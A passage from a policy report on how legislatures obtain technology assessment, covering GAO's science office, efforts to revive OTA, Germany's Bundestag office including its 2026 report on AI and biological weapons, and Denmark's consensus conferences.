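CBO may have survived for reasons other than the law requiring its estimates. It usually answered faster than OTA, often with a single number. Balancing the budget was also the Republicans' central aim, so they might have protected CBO even without that law.

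Two joint committees funded by the same bill help test the idea. By law, the Internal Revenue Service had to report any proposed tax refund above $1 million to the Joint Committee on Taxation before paying it. The committee's staff found errors or other issues in 9 per cent of cases. The House bill contained wording that might have limited these reviews, but members removed it without a recorded vote, and the committee kept its full budget. The Joint Committee on Printing also had legal duties, overseeing the Government Printing Office, but the House bill gave it no money and transferred its work to ordinary committees.

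Being responsible for a required step therefore seems to protect an adviser only if powerful people want the step done and cannot easily give it to someone else. Quality mattered less in 1995, when Packard praised OTA's staff while closing their office and GAO survived despite complaints about shoddy work. A law could give an AI-based assessor some of CBO's protection by requiring its forecast before a public funder approved certain dangerous experiments. But if the law did not say who must make the forecast, the funder could buy a cheaper one from a contractor running a similar model.

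## What replaced the office, from GAO's assessments to the 2026 revival bill

After OTA closed, Congress asked the National Academies for more studies, but its use of the Academies soon returned to its earlier level, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, set up a small centre for technology and engineering in 2000. The next year congressional negotiators told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment.

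The negotiators left the choice of subject open. Three senators asked GAO to examine technologies for border control, and six House members wrote in support of the trial. GAO settled on biometrics, which identify people by physical features such as fingerprints. It followed its normal audit procedures and used a standing contract with the National Academies to hold two meetings, where 35 outside experts gave advice on the technology and its effects on privacy and civil liberties. The negotiators had wanted results by June 2002, and GAO published the report that November. The work took about a year, compared with 18 to 24 months for a typical OTA study.

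### Small sums and a new office

Congress liked the trial but was slow to pay for more. Senate appropriators proposed $1 million for three further studies in fiscal year 2003, but the final law left the money out. GAO went ahead with a study of cybersecurity anyway. It then asked for $545,000 to hire four people and do one assessment a year. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment that would have given GAO $30 million for a new assessment centre. Senate appropriators also told GAO to take on only subjects of national importance that the leaders of both chambers supported. This was stricter than OTA's rule, which let a single committee chair request a study.

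Congress began regularly funding GAO's assessments in fiscal year 2008, with $2.5 million. Senate appropriators said they had considered a separate body but decided against it because of the budget.

GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, slightly fewer than one a year. In 2019, on instructions from Congress, it opened an office for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics and announced plans to increase the office's analysts from 49 to 140. That would have nearly matched OTA's permanent staff of 143.

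The office's current size is harder to determine. Brown (2026), GAO's acting head, presented the agency's plans to the House in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, but did not list the science office separately or show how much of the money would pay for technology assessment. The office publishes full assessments with policy options, two-page summaries, and a new series of papers on scientific trends. GAO also holds weekly information sessions for congressional staff on science and on budget law. Brown did not say how long an assessment usually takes, but she acknowledged that Congress was setting shorter deadlines and asked for money to speed up GAO's work.

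### The generative AI assessment

In 2025 GAO published an assessment of generative AI. Like an OTA report, it covered the technology's possible effects and offered options for increasing the benefits or reducing the problems. GAO warned that generative AI could help people do harm, but said firm conclusions were difficult, partly because private developers did not disclose some key technical information. GAO can demand records from federal agencies but has no general right to those of private companies. An AI-based assessor would have the same trouble with research at an AI company unless the law gave it access, as Jason Abaluck proposes.

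There is little sign that Congress acted on the assessment. In her statement the following March, Brown counted more than 30 provisions based on GAO's work in the spending bills for fiscal year 2026 alone, but none of her examples came from a technology assessment. Those from other laws included limits on how states tax health care providers, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would save $191 billion over ten years, and permanent sharing of death records to prevent government payments to people who have died.

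Brown was choosing examples to impress appropriators, so the omission does not prove that the assessment had no effect. But it shows that foresight fits awkwardly in an agency that justifies itself by the money it saves. GAO says its work regularly returns more than 70 times its funding. An office that helped prevent a laboratory accident could not add the savings to that figure, because nobody could show that the accident would otherwise have happened.

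Most of GAO's recent subjects also have little to do with research hazards. Its first trend paper covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. Brown said the next assessments would cover topics including hydrogen energy, water quality sensors and ways to use fewer critical minerals.

### What a home in an audit agency offers

Congress appropriated $811.9 million for GAO for fiscal year 2026. GAO routinely works for the chairs or senior minority members of more than 90 per cent of standing committees, so a change of majority would not remove all its established clients in one chamber, the way it did for OTA in 1995. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves for fifteen years and can be removed only by impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress, whereas OTA's Board could dismiss OTA's director at any time. Politicians who want to show that they can abolish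 something would also gain little from closing a small science office inside a large agency.

But the science office has a weaker legal basis than OTA had. As of 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had never passed a law authorizing GAO to do technology assessments, and had relied instead on instructions in the reports that accompany yearly spending bills. A comptroller general who lost interest in the subject could probably shrink the office without a vote in Congress.

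GAO's audit habits are another drawback. An auditor compares what an agency did with what the law or good practice required, and can usually find records of both, but no such records exist for an experiment that has not taken place. In 1995 Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, objected that GAO employed "auditors and accountants, not scientists". GAO has since hired many scientists, which weakens his objection somewhat, but in 2007 Senate appropriators told it to adapt its existing procedures to technology assessment. Those procedures make a report harder to attack, but they may also discourage early warnings that rest mainly on expert judgment.

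GAO depends on requests even more than OTA did. At least 95 per cent of its resources go to work that Congress has requested or required by law, which leaves at most 5 per cent for dangers that nobody in Congress has raised. In 1977, by contrast, OTA's Board set aside about a quarter of its assessment funds for long-term subjects.

### The attempts to cut GAO's budget

GAO also checks whether the president spends money as Congress intended. A 1974 law restricts impoundment (withholding money that Congress has appropriated) and allows the comptroller general to sue for release of the money. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws. The White House budget office replied that GAO has no authority over the administration because it is part of the legislative branch (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*).

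In June 2025 House Republicans proposed giving GAO $415.4 million for fiscal year 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025) put the reduction at $396.5 million, nearly half the agency's appropriation. A subcommittee approved the bill 6 to 4 and the full Appropriations Committee approved it 34 to 28, both on party lines. Democrats called the cut retribution for GAO's findings on withheld funds, according to Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025), and predicted that it would cost the government billions of dollars in lost savings.

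That is an opposing party's account of Republican motives, but the committee's next bill gives it some support. In May 2026 the committee voted, again by 34 to 28, to give GAO $611.9 million for fiscal year 2027, a cut of about 25 per cent. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, warned that the cut could eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. The bill would also stop GAO from suing over impounded money unless Congress first authorised the lawsuit. That restriction would save very little money, so saving money cannot be the bill's only purpose.

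The first cut did not become law. Congress gave GAO $811.9 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as the year before. On 12 November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft for 2027. According to Heller, the draft would give GAO the $860 million it had requested and contains no restriction on lawsuits. Congress had not yet agreed on a full-year figure, and the government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December.

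GAO's staff has shrunk even under the flat budget, because pay and health insurance cost more each year. Brown expected GAO to have 10.2 per cent fewer staff in fiscal year 2027 than at the end of fiscal year 2024, even if Congress granted her full request. The agency has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025. The president nominates the comptroller general, who runs GAO, and the Senate confirms the choice, so the White House has a say in GAO's leadership that it never had in OTA's.

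The reported arguments over these cuts had nothing to do with technology assessment. A team forecasting research hazards inside GAO would have some protection from people who disliked its forecasts, but it could lose staff because of a dispute over withheld funds. So far, GAO has been more secure than OTA was. It survived a large cut in the 1990s, and the House committee failed to impose a larger one for 2026, whereas OTA lost all its funding in a single year.

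### Attempts to bring OTA back

The most successful attempt to revive OTA came in 2019, soon after Democrats regained control of the House. *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* (Cahlink, 2019) reported a proposal to give the office $6 million for fiscal year 2020. The Congressional Research Service records that the House approved the money but the final law left it out. The sum was about 18 per cent of OTA's 1995 funding in 2019 dollars, enough for a much smaller office of about 36 people at OTA's old ratio of funding to staff.

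Congress had meanwhile ordered a study of whether it needed a separate body for scientific advice. The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent organisation that advises governments on management, carried out the study and recommended strengthening CRS and GAO, appointing a science and technology adviser to Congress, and setting up a council to coordinate sources of advice. The Academy said it had not evaluated reviving OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO's capacity since 2002. Its recommendations therefore support improving the existing agencies, but they are not evidence that those agencies would do better than a new OTA.

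Supporters have since introduced several bills to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and change how it works. The 2019 version would have sped up assessments, made the final ones public and let any member of Congress request one, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019), from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, lists 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican. The 2022 version had 32 sponsors and the 2023 version had 11, all of them Democrats. None of the three got past the House Administration Committee.

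The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to study biotechnology and national security, offered two other approaches in July 2026. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's science office into law for ten years, add regular scanning for new developments, and appropriate $13.4 million a year for the whole period. If the final wording provided the money itself, instead of authorising later Congresses to provide it, the office would not have to win a new appropriation every year. Unlike OTA's opponents, its opponents would have to pass a law to take the money away.

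NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) takes up the idea of a science and technology adviser. Any member could ask the adviser's office for an assessment, and federal agencies would have to supply information on request unless a law prohibited it. But either chamber could remove the adviser by resolution, so a House majority angered by one report could do so without the Senate's agreement. The draft does not specify a budget. Both bills were NSCEB's *Legislative Drafts*, which the commission offered as starting points for discussion, and in July they still needed sponsors in both chambers.

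### The Congressional Office of Technology bill

On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 10946 with three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. In Rep. Don Beyer's announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Sean Casten of Illinois said he could judge energy technologies himself but lacked that expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Obernolte's support gives the bill a better claim to be bipartisan than the 2022 and 2023 versions had. The bill has very little time, because it will lapse and have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

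The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). This deadline is the provision that differs most from OTA's practice, and it addresses the complaint that OTA's studies arrived after Congress had written the legislation. It would have helped in 1977, when an office could have told members within two weeks which of the findings used against the recombinant DNA bills were still drafts.

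Two weeks is too short for new research or a proper outside review. In that time, an office could estimate the danger of an unfamiliar line of research only if somebody had already done most of the work. Readers may also mistake a fast answer for the office's official view, as they did with Ashton Carter's missile-defence paper in 1984. The 2023 version of the bill would have allowed staff to brief members and advise on legislation without Board review, provided they relied on existing research and their own expertise.

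Requests could also overwhelm a small office. If any member could submit questions, as the 2019 and 2023 bills would have allowed, and each of the 535 voting members submitted one a year, the office would face about ten new deadlines a week. OTA's rules prevented this, but left most members with no reason to care whether OTA survived. A looser rule would probably be worth the extra work, though the office would need a way to refuse questions.

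The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) addressed another weakness in those rules. It would have required the office to do equal numbers of assessments for members of each party, as far as practicable, and the leaders of both parties to appoint the Board jointly. Had these provisions been in force before 1995, OTA would have had Republican clients in the House, though those clients might not have liked its assessments.

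H.R. 10946 would also let the office borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research groups for up to a year. This could bring in specialists who would not take a permanent government job, and it would keep the office's knowledge current in fast-changing fields such as AI. OTA had already used temporary staff for particular studies, so this provision is less of a change than the deadline.

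A one-year post is shorter than most OTA studies and leaves little time to become useful to a committee. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists argues that advice depends on people who know both the research and the politics, and who build relationships through which questions reach scientists and evidence reaches legislators. She thinks OTA needed most of a decade to earn trust. Someone on a one-year post would leave at about the time committee staff had learned to call them for advice. Borrowed experts may also have to assess their own employers' work. An engineer on leave from an AI company, for instance, would be poorly placed to judge the dangers of that company's research.

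The bill would require the new office to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating work, which responds to Ron Packard's 1995 complaint about duplication. That complaint would be harder to answer now, because GAO had published no technology assessments in 1995 and has since been doing them for more than twenty years. Coordination can prevent duplicate reports, but it does not explain why Congress needs both GAO and the new office. The sponsors would do better to point to what GAO finds difficult, such as answering quickly and studying dangers that have not yet left any records to audit.

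H.R. 10946 would improve the rules of an office that closed for lack of funds, but it would leave funding to a later spending bill. Will reports that the bill names no sum for the office, and that its supporters most recently requested $6 million. None of the provisions Will describes would require a committee to consult the office before acting, so the office would depend, as OTA did, on members choosing to use it.

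## The German Bundestag's office and why it has lasted

European parliaments organise technology assessment in three main ways. In France, a committee of deputies and senators directs the studies and writes the reports. The United Kingdom has an office of advisers inside parliament, and Germany contracts an outside research institute to run an office. Bodies of all three kinds belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA). EPTA's *Organisational rules* require a full member to serve a parliament and have its own budget and secretariat. EPTA's *Full Members* lists 14 full members and ten associates, although EPTA elsewhere gives the total as 23. The associates include the United States and Denmark, where the national technology board lost its state grant.

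### Sixteen years of debate

The Christian Democrats proposed a German office in 1973, when they were in opposition, and Germans debating the idea saw OTA as a model in many respects. Other parties later made proposals, but the Bundestag, Germany's elected federal parliament, did not agree on one for years. The delay is not surprising, because ministers can already call on the civil service, and a governing party therefore has less reason than the opposition to pay for other experts, who might help its opponents.

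The Bundestag office's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* describes three competing models that a commission of inquiry had set out by 1989. The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, who were now in government, wanted the research committee to direct the work and an outside institution to carry it out. The Social Democrats wanted a scientific unit of about 15 people inside parliament. The Greens wanted a foundation run by members of the Bundestag and outside experts. In November 1989 the governing parties used their majority to pass their own model.

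The office began as a trial. In August 1990, after a call for tenders, the Bundestag signed a three-year contract with the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, which later became part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). In March 1993 the Bundestag made the arrangement permanent. The Social Democrats, who had preferred a different model four years earlier, this time sponsored the motion with the governing parties.

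According to the handbook of the Bundestag (2025), parliament chose an outside institute in order to draw on expertise Germany already had, keep the administration flexible, and reduce the risk of party influence. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) appoints the office's head in consultation with the research committee. Neither KIT nor the Bundestag may tell the staff how to carry out their work for parliament. Since 2002, Armin Grunwald has led both the office and the Karlsruhe institute that runs it.

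### Five-year contracts and a small budget

The Karlsruhe institute has run the office from the start, though its partners have changed several times. Its contracts now last five years, and the current one runs until 31 August 2028. The research committee renewed the arrangement unanimously in 2018 and again in 2023, both times after a competition.

KIT's *Technology Assessment* (2023) put the research team at ten people and the annual budget at about €2.6 million, which also has to pay for the partner institutes and outside experts. Adjusted for inflation, the budget is less than a tenth of OTA's final budget. KIT's *Bundestag wishes more scientific advice* (2016) had reported an increase to the same €2.6 million, so the budget lost value as German consumer prices rose by more than a fifth between 2016 and 2023.

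A five-year contract probably protects the office better than a yearly appropriation protected OTA. A party that wanted to close the office would have to wait for the contract to expire or break it, and either would give the office's supporters time to organise. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong this protection is. When somebody asked for the contracts in 2022, the Bundestag replied that they would probably contain business secrets.

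The next renewal is due by the summer of 2028, and the next regular federal election in early 2029. If both dates hold, the present Bundestag will decide who runs the office for most of the next Bundestag's term.

### How the parties choose the questions

Any committee or parliamentary group can propose a topic. According to the Bundestag office's *About us*, staff then write an opinion on whether and how they could study it. Rapporteurs, one from each parliamentary group, discuss the proposals with the staff and select topics by consensus. The full research committee makes the formal decision and agrees the cost and timetable of each study with the head of the office.

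The rapporteurs meet about once a month while parliament is sitting. They review each final report and advise the committee on whether to accept it and publish it as an official parliamentary paper. Under the handbook, they must check that the work fulfils the contract and is useful to parliament, but they need not agree with its conclusions. Similarly, members of OTA's Board could vote to release a report they disliked. After publication, the Bundestag can refer the report to other committees, and members sometimes debate it in the full chamber.

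The consensus rule gives every parliamentary group, including those in opposition, a say in the office's programme. A similar rule would have helped OTA when control of the House changed in 1995. The rule also makes it hard for a party to use a study to embarrass its rivals, because those rivals have to agree to the study.

The drawback of consensus is that any group can, in effect, block a question. In 2026 the parties and committees put forward around 50 proposals. In June the committee approved three full projects and nine short studies, and the Bundestag office will write briefs on six more topics. About 32 proposals went no further. Most of them probably failed because ten researchers cannot study 50 subjects, but under consensus no one can tell from the final list whether a party also objected to some of them.

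The approved topics include AI agents, antibiotic resistance, microplastics and geothermal energy. The office describes another project as an analysis of how dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications, could strengthen Germany's defence and competitiveness. All parties can support that question more easily than one about which German laboratories are doing work too dangerous to continue. The staff may still cover the dangers, but the wording of a request influences where they spend their time.

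The office has studied some hazardous subjects despite the need for consensus. In 2024 and 2025 it completed a study of gene drives. It found that they might help control invasive species and some diseases carried by insects and other animals, but could also have irreversible effects on the environment. It called for controllable systems, reliable risk testing and clear conditions for approval. The parties have also commissioned a study of military uses of quantum technology.

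The office also looks for its own subjects through horizon scanning, a regular search for new developments. In principle, this can pick up research hazards that no politician has asked about. However, the 18 horizon-scanning briefs from 2024 and 2025 listed in its activity report (Bundestag office, 2026) cover subjects such as football analytics, the future of libraries, bridge repair and textile recycling. The closest to a research hazard is probably the brief on transplanting pig organs into people, which discusses the risk of infection.

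### A report on AI and biological weapons

The office's report on AI and biotechnology is its closest recent work to a forecast of research hazards. The Bundestag's defence committee proposed the subject, and work began in September 2024. The main worry was that AI could help people, especially those without specialist training, make biological weapons.

The office commissioned outside experts to study parts of the problem. A peace research centre at the University of Hamburg (ZNF) and a university in Vienna studied the knowledge and technology needed to turn a biological agent into a weapon. The work took five months, and the team presented its results in March 2025, according to ZNF's account of the project, *Biotechnology And Artificial Intelligence*.

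By then the governing coalition had collapsed and Germans had elected a new Bundestag. The members who had asked for the study may no longer have been there to read it. The contract and the project continued, but the election interrupted the office's contact with parliament. The new research committee formed in May 2025, and the rapporteurs did not resume their monthly meetings until September. An urgent warning that needed the committee's acceptance that spring would have had to wait.

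The official printed version of the Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) is dated 10 June 2026, while the office says the committee approved the report on 8 July. By either date, the study took about 21 or 22 months, roughly as long as a typical OTA assessment.

The Bundestag office's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, a summary in English, considers three ways AI might increase the danger. Chatbots might give people knowledge they would otherwise lack, specialised models might design new toxins or pathogens, and automated laboratories might reduce the need for practical skill.

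The evidence on chatbots was mixed. Several newer models scored well above human experts on written tests of relevant knowledge. In one study, students with little or no background in biology who used several models together sometimes matched or beat experts on such questions. But in the first large laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 were no more help than ordinary internet tools to inexperienced students attempting the basic tasks needed to produce a fairly simple virus.

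The design models raised a different problem. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences. Researchers had shown that AI could redesign a protein toxin so that its genetic sequence passed these checks while the toxin would presumably still work. Other experiments suggested that many redesigned proteins, particularly large ones, stop working. The office was unsure whether AI could design an entirely new pathogen, partly because developers lacked enough good training data.

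The office concluded that AI was unlikely to make biological weapons much easier to produce for people with little or no specialist knowledge, and that nobody could reliably forecast how this would change. These conclusions are a reasonable account of the evidence, but the office gave no probabilities, and a word like "unlikely" does little to help a committee decide how much to spend on precautions.

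The evidence was also going out of date quickly. The models in the laboratory trial were about a year old when the committee accepted the report, and AI companies had since released much more capable ones. The office acknowledged that newer models might perform differently and that people with more training might benefit more. An AI-based assessor could review the literature every week, but it would still have to wait for new laboratory trials.

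As in its other studies, the office relied on public knowledge and expert opinions. This method is better suited to assessing what a student can do with a chatbot than to assessing secret state programmes, which the office thought were the most likely source of large-scale weapons. OTA's 1981 study of genetics had the same weakness.

### What the office proposed, and what has changed

The office gave the Bundestag several options. Germany could support plans for a European law that would require all companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. It could also require scientists with public grants to buy DNA only from companies that screen. The second option would be easier to adopt, since Germany would not have to wait for the rest of Europe, but it would not affect privately funded work.

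Another option was to control access to the most powerful biological design models. The office warned that this could hold back medical research, including work on defences against the same pathogens, and suggested that a panel of experts weigh these drawbacks. The panel could also help run an "if-then" strategy, in which new findings would trigger a new risk assessment and the government would then tighten or relax its rules. Such a panel would do much of the work this report describes for an AI-based assessor, and it would be more clearly connected to decisions than a single report is.

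The committee's chair, former health minister Karl Lauterbach, opened its public hearing on 8 July. The office's programme allowed 90 minutes for a presentation of the findings, talks by five outside experts and discussion. The speakers included the head of the German armed forces' microbiology institute and a researcher who studies AI for the biosecurity group SecureBio. In August the office announced the report in *AI and biotechnology* (2026), and specialist media covered the subject.

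The report was well timed, because Europe's rules on DNA screening were still under discussion. The hearing is the clearest result so far, but a few months is too soon to expect a new law. If Germany adopts mandatory screening, it will be hard to attribute this to the report, because the European plan already existed when the office recommended supporting it.

### Evidence of use

The best figures on how much the office's reports are used come from the Bundestag's own handbook, which counts those that committees considered between 1991 and March 2022. One committee takes the lead on each report, and others may advise it.

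| Period | Reports with a lead committee | Led by the research committee | Led by another committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2009 | 53 | 26 | 27 |
| 2010–2016 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 2017–March 2022 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 39 | 51 |

More than half the reports went mainly to committees that did not run the office, such as those for agriculture, health and the economy. On average, nearly four further committees advised on each report. This suggests that interest in the work extended beyond a few enthusiasts for technology assessment. But a committee can spend as little as ten minutes on a report on its agenda, so the figures measure attention at most.

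The other evidence is weaker. The office counted more than 75,000 visitors to its website in 2025, up from about 50,000 in 2024, and more than 100 mentions in national newspapers and specialist media over the two years. Each year, 25 publications accounted for about half of all downloads and page views. The office acknowledges that such data cannot show how closely anyone engaged with the content.

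It also gives examples of the office's influence on the executive. The office's work on recycled materials contributed to talks between ministries on a national strategy for the circular economy, and its study of cyberattacks on the food supply led to further discussions with federal and state authorities. These claims are modest enough to be believable, but they come from the office itself, and none of them describes a resulting decision.

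In 1997 the office devoted an issue of its newsletter to the use of its reports, and in 2010 the Bundestag published a report taking stock of its technology assessment. Both were self-assessments. Independent researchers could get much better evidence by asking members in a survey to name a vote or an amendment that a report had changed.

### Experiments with AI tools

Since 2024 the office has been testing whether generative AI can help its staff search for, organise and present complex information. A data scientist, Johanna Mehler, joined the effort in February 2025. Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* that ChatGPT first astonished many of them, then left them unsure what it meant for an office that advises parliament.

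In November 2025 the Bundestag office (2025) published guidelines that cover every stage of a study, from planning to publicity. The rapporteurs who discussed them with staff were particularly interested in how the office would protect scientific integrity and independent, nonpartisan judgment. This suggests that politicians may have similar concerns about an AI-based assessor, since even members who already trusted the office wanted to know whether its judgments would remain independent.

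So far, the office has mostly used AI in a supporting role. For example, it used Microsoft Copilot and the writing tool DeepL Write for some steps in preparing its latest activity report, and stated that it remained responsible for the content. Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, treat the effect of AI on quality assurance as a question they are still working on. In Bern in 2025, staff from several European offices compared their experience with the tools. None of these examples involves asking a model to estimate how likely a line of research is to cause harm.

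### Shared control or low stakes

The office has now lasted longer than OTA did. Each new majority has kept it, though the chancellorship has changed parties four times since 1990.

One explanation is that shared control protects the office. A party that expects to lose power eventually has a good reason to keep an office that will still take its requests in opposition. The voting record fits this explanation well. The governing parties created the office over the opposition's objections, but by 1993 the largest opposition party was helping to make it permanent, and the 2018 and 2023 renewals were unanimous. The committee that voted in 2023 had members from every parliamentary group, from the Left to the far-right AfD.

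A less flattering explanation is that the office seldom obstructs anyone. No law requires a minister or a research funder to wait for one of its reports. It costs less than 0.3 per cent of the Bundestag's budget of more than €1 billion, so abolishing it would save very little. The same was nearly true of OTA, but its opponents cared more about the symbolism of closing an agency than about the money.

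Germany's parliamentary system also makes critical reports less of a threat to the government. In the United States, Congress can refuse to fund a president's favourite programme, so opponents of missile defence could use OTA's studies to argue against funding it. In Germany the majority in parliament normally supports the government, so a critical report may embarrass a minister but is much less likely to make the minister lose a vote.

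In January 2025 the office published a short study which concluded that nuclear fusion was not expected to contribute much to Germany's energy transition or climate targets. A few months later, the new governing parties agreed on the goal of building the world's first fusion reactor in Germany. A reactor could be worth building for other reasons, but the study hardly helped the government's plans. The government went ahead, and the office kept its contract and received a new programme of work the following year. This shows that the office can publish an unwelcome finding, but it is a small test, because the finding did not stop anything and the government therefore had little reason to retaliate.

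The two explanations overlap, because shared control also reduces the chance of a serious conflict. Each party has a reason to keep the office partly because it can stop the office from asking the questions that party would find most damaging. Shared control probably explains why no party has tried to close the office after an election, but it is much less certain to protect an office whose forecasts regularly delayed research that a government wanted. An AI-based assessor could copy the German system of cross-party control and long contracts, but it would face pressure that the Bundestag office has largely avoided if funders had to obtain its forecast before approving dangerous experiments.

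## The Danish Board of Technology and the loss of its state grant

Denmark set up its technology board in 1986, a few years before Germany opened the Bundestag office. The board had to inform the public as well as advise parliament, and it became known abroad for asking ordinary citizens to judge new technologies. According to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the original board was temporary, and parliament replaced it in 1995 with a permanent body, the Danish Board of Technology.

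The Danish board had a good deal of independence under the 1995 law, which is reprinted in the Danish parliament's 2012 bill to repeal it (Folketinget, *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*). The board's governors chose its subjects, and parliament and ministers could only make suggestions. The research minister picked the chair and three of the ten other governors, while unions, employers, local authorities and similar groups nominated the rest. Members of parliament could not be governors, whereas OTA's Board consisted entirely of members of Congress. Parliament still controlled the Danish board's grant, which it set in each year's budget.

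### How a consensus conference works

Since the 1970s, American health officials had held consensus conferences at which a panel of medical experts judged a treatment. The Danish board kept the format but put lay people on the panel.

The organisers look for about 15 people with no professional stake in the subject. Participedia, a database of public participation projects, describes the selection as a lottery, but the organisers usually also balance the volunteers by age, sex, education, occupation and region. This makes the panel varied, but it is not a true random sample, because people who give up several weekends are probably more curious than average.

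The panel spends two weekends preparing. Its members read background material to learn the basics of the subject, agree on their questions with a facilitator's help, and have a say in which experts to invite. At the conference, the experts answer these questions in public and the panel cross-examines them. The panel then withdraws to write its report, seeking agreement where possible, and reads it aloud. Experts may correct factual mistakes but cannot change the conclusions. The report then goes to parliament and the press.

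Times Higher Education reported that British organisers borrowed the method in 1994 for a conference on plant biotechnology, where 16 lay people prepared seven questions and debated them with experts for three days. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* describes a four-day meeting in a Copenhagen theatre in September 1995, where its panel considered whether Denmark should allow gene therapy.

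The method suits questions that technical work cannot settle, such as which harms matter most. A 1987 dispute shows why the method was attractive. A pesticide factory in Køge wanted to use a hazardous chemical, and a Danish engineers' society thought the risk assessments were fairly thorough, but residents and local politicians rejected the plan. The society blamed this partly on a lack of trust in the assessments. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the assessments may have been credible but not legitimate. Public questioning is less suitable for some research hazards, because an expert who answered fully might have to explain how to cause the harm.

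### The 1987 conference and animal research

In 1987 the Danish board held a conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliamentary records show that parliament refused to fund gene technology in animals under a national research programme, but they give little reason to think that the conference caused the refusal, as has been claimed. If it did, this would be a rare case of technology assessment leading a state to turn down a line of research.

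The government had proposed the programme in November 1986, with DKK 500 million to spend over four years. On 7 May 1987 parliament's research committee published its report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), which ruled out support for experiments in the genetic manipulation of humans and higher animals. Parliament approved the programme two weeks later by 103 votes to 6.

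The restriction was narrower than usually described. Scientists could still use the programme's money for experiments on the cells of higher animals. The restriction was a condition on a grant, so it did not cover research that companies or other funders paid for. It applied for at most the four years of the programme, unless a later programme repeated it. In September 1992 the Danish board held a conference on "technological animals". Skovgaard's contribution, *Consensus conference on technological animals 23-25 September 1992* (1992), covered the economics and the agricultural research. Denmark was still preparing a law on animal cloning in 2003, according to *Dyrekloning* (Reuss, 2003).

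The timing also casts doubt on the usual account. In the final debate on 21 May, recorded in Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987), Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists said the board had just held its conference. It is unclear whether this was before 7 May, when the exclusion was already in the committee's report. If the conference came later, it cannot have caused the exclusion.

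Olesen was also the only speaker to mention the conference. She said the participants had disagreed about gene technology but had all come away with doubts. She argued that Denmark should hold a proper public debate before paying for any of the research, and her party voted against the programme.

Members who welcomed the exclusion explained it differently. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, recalled meetings around the country where the thought of "fantasy animals" had terrified people. She said the change came about partly because parliament had taken time to discuss the subject. The committee's chairman, Rahbæk Møller, said that nobody needed to fear any longer that the programme would produce mythical beasts.

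Such fears were older than the conference. Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, describes a heated public debate in the mid-1980s, followed by a 1986 law that virtually banned the release of genetically modified organisms. The conference may have strengthened the case for caution, but the exclusion looks more like a concession to public opinion that made a large research programme easier to accept. Nobody in the final debate estimated the danger from animal experiments, so the exclusion is a poor precedent for a legislature acting on a forecast.

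The Danish board did gain from the decision. Parliament gave it DKK 3 million in 1987 for public information and technology assessment on biotechnology, and planned to spend DKK 6 million in 1988. The engineers' society had asked for much more than the 4 per cent of the programme's budget that the government first proposed. It also wanted assessments to carry more weight in the main decisions, but parliament left them advisory.

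Bertel Haarder, the education minister, had replied that Denmark did not have enough qualified people to do many more risk assessments, and that it should make better use of foreign ones. AI models could ease such a shortage, but they would not have given the assessments more weight.

### Results claimed for later work

The Danish board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011. Supporters credit two of the early ones with limits on food irradiation and on employers' use of genetic tests. Both claims need the same check as the 1987 story, in which parliament did act but probably for other reasons. Even if both are right, they cover only two of more than 20 conferences. According to the report on gene therapy, the panel had contributed to "upcoming decisions" in parliament, but this was more a hope than a finding because parliament had not yet made them.

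In January 2012, when its survival was at risk, the board (Teknologirådet) listed its main results in its reply to the government's consultation, *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag*. It said its energy studies had warned early of expensive oil and prompted political action, its reports on public computer systems had produced large savings, and its work on chemicals had led to REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law. The last claim is hard to believe, because many governments and interest groups shaped that law. The board did not mention the 1987 decision or credit any result to a consensus conference.

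Parliament's requests for hearings had also fallen markedly in about five years. According to EPTA's account, Danish members of parliament generally valued the board's work, but a decade of sharp division between left and right had reduced their interest in independent assessments.

### An attack that failed

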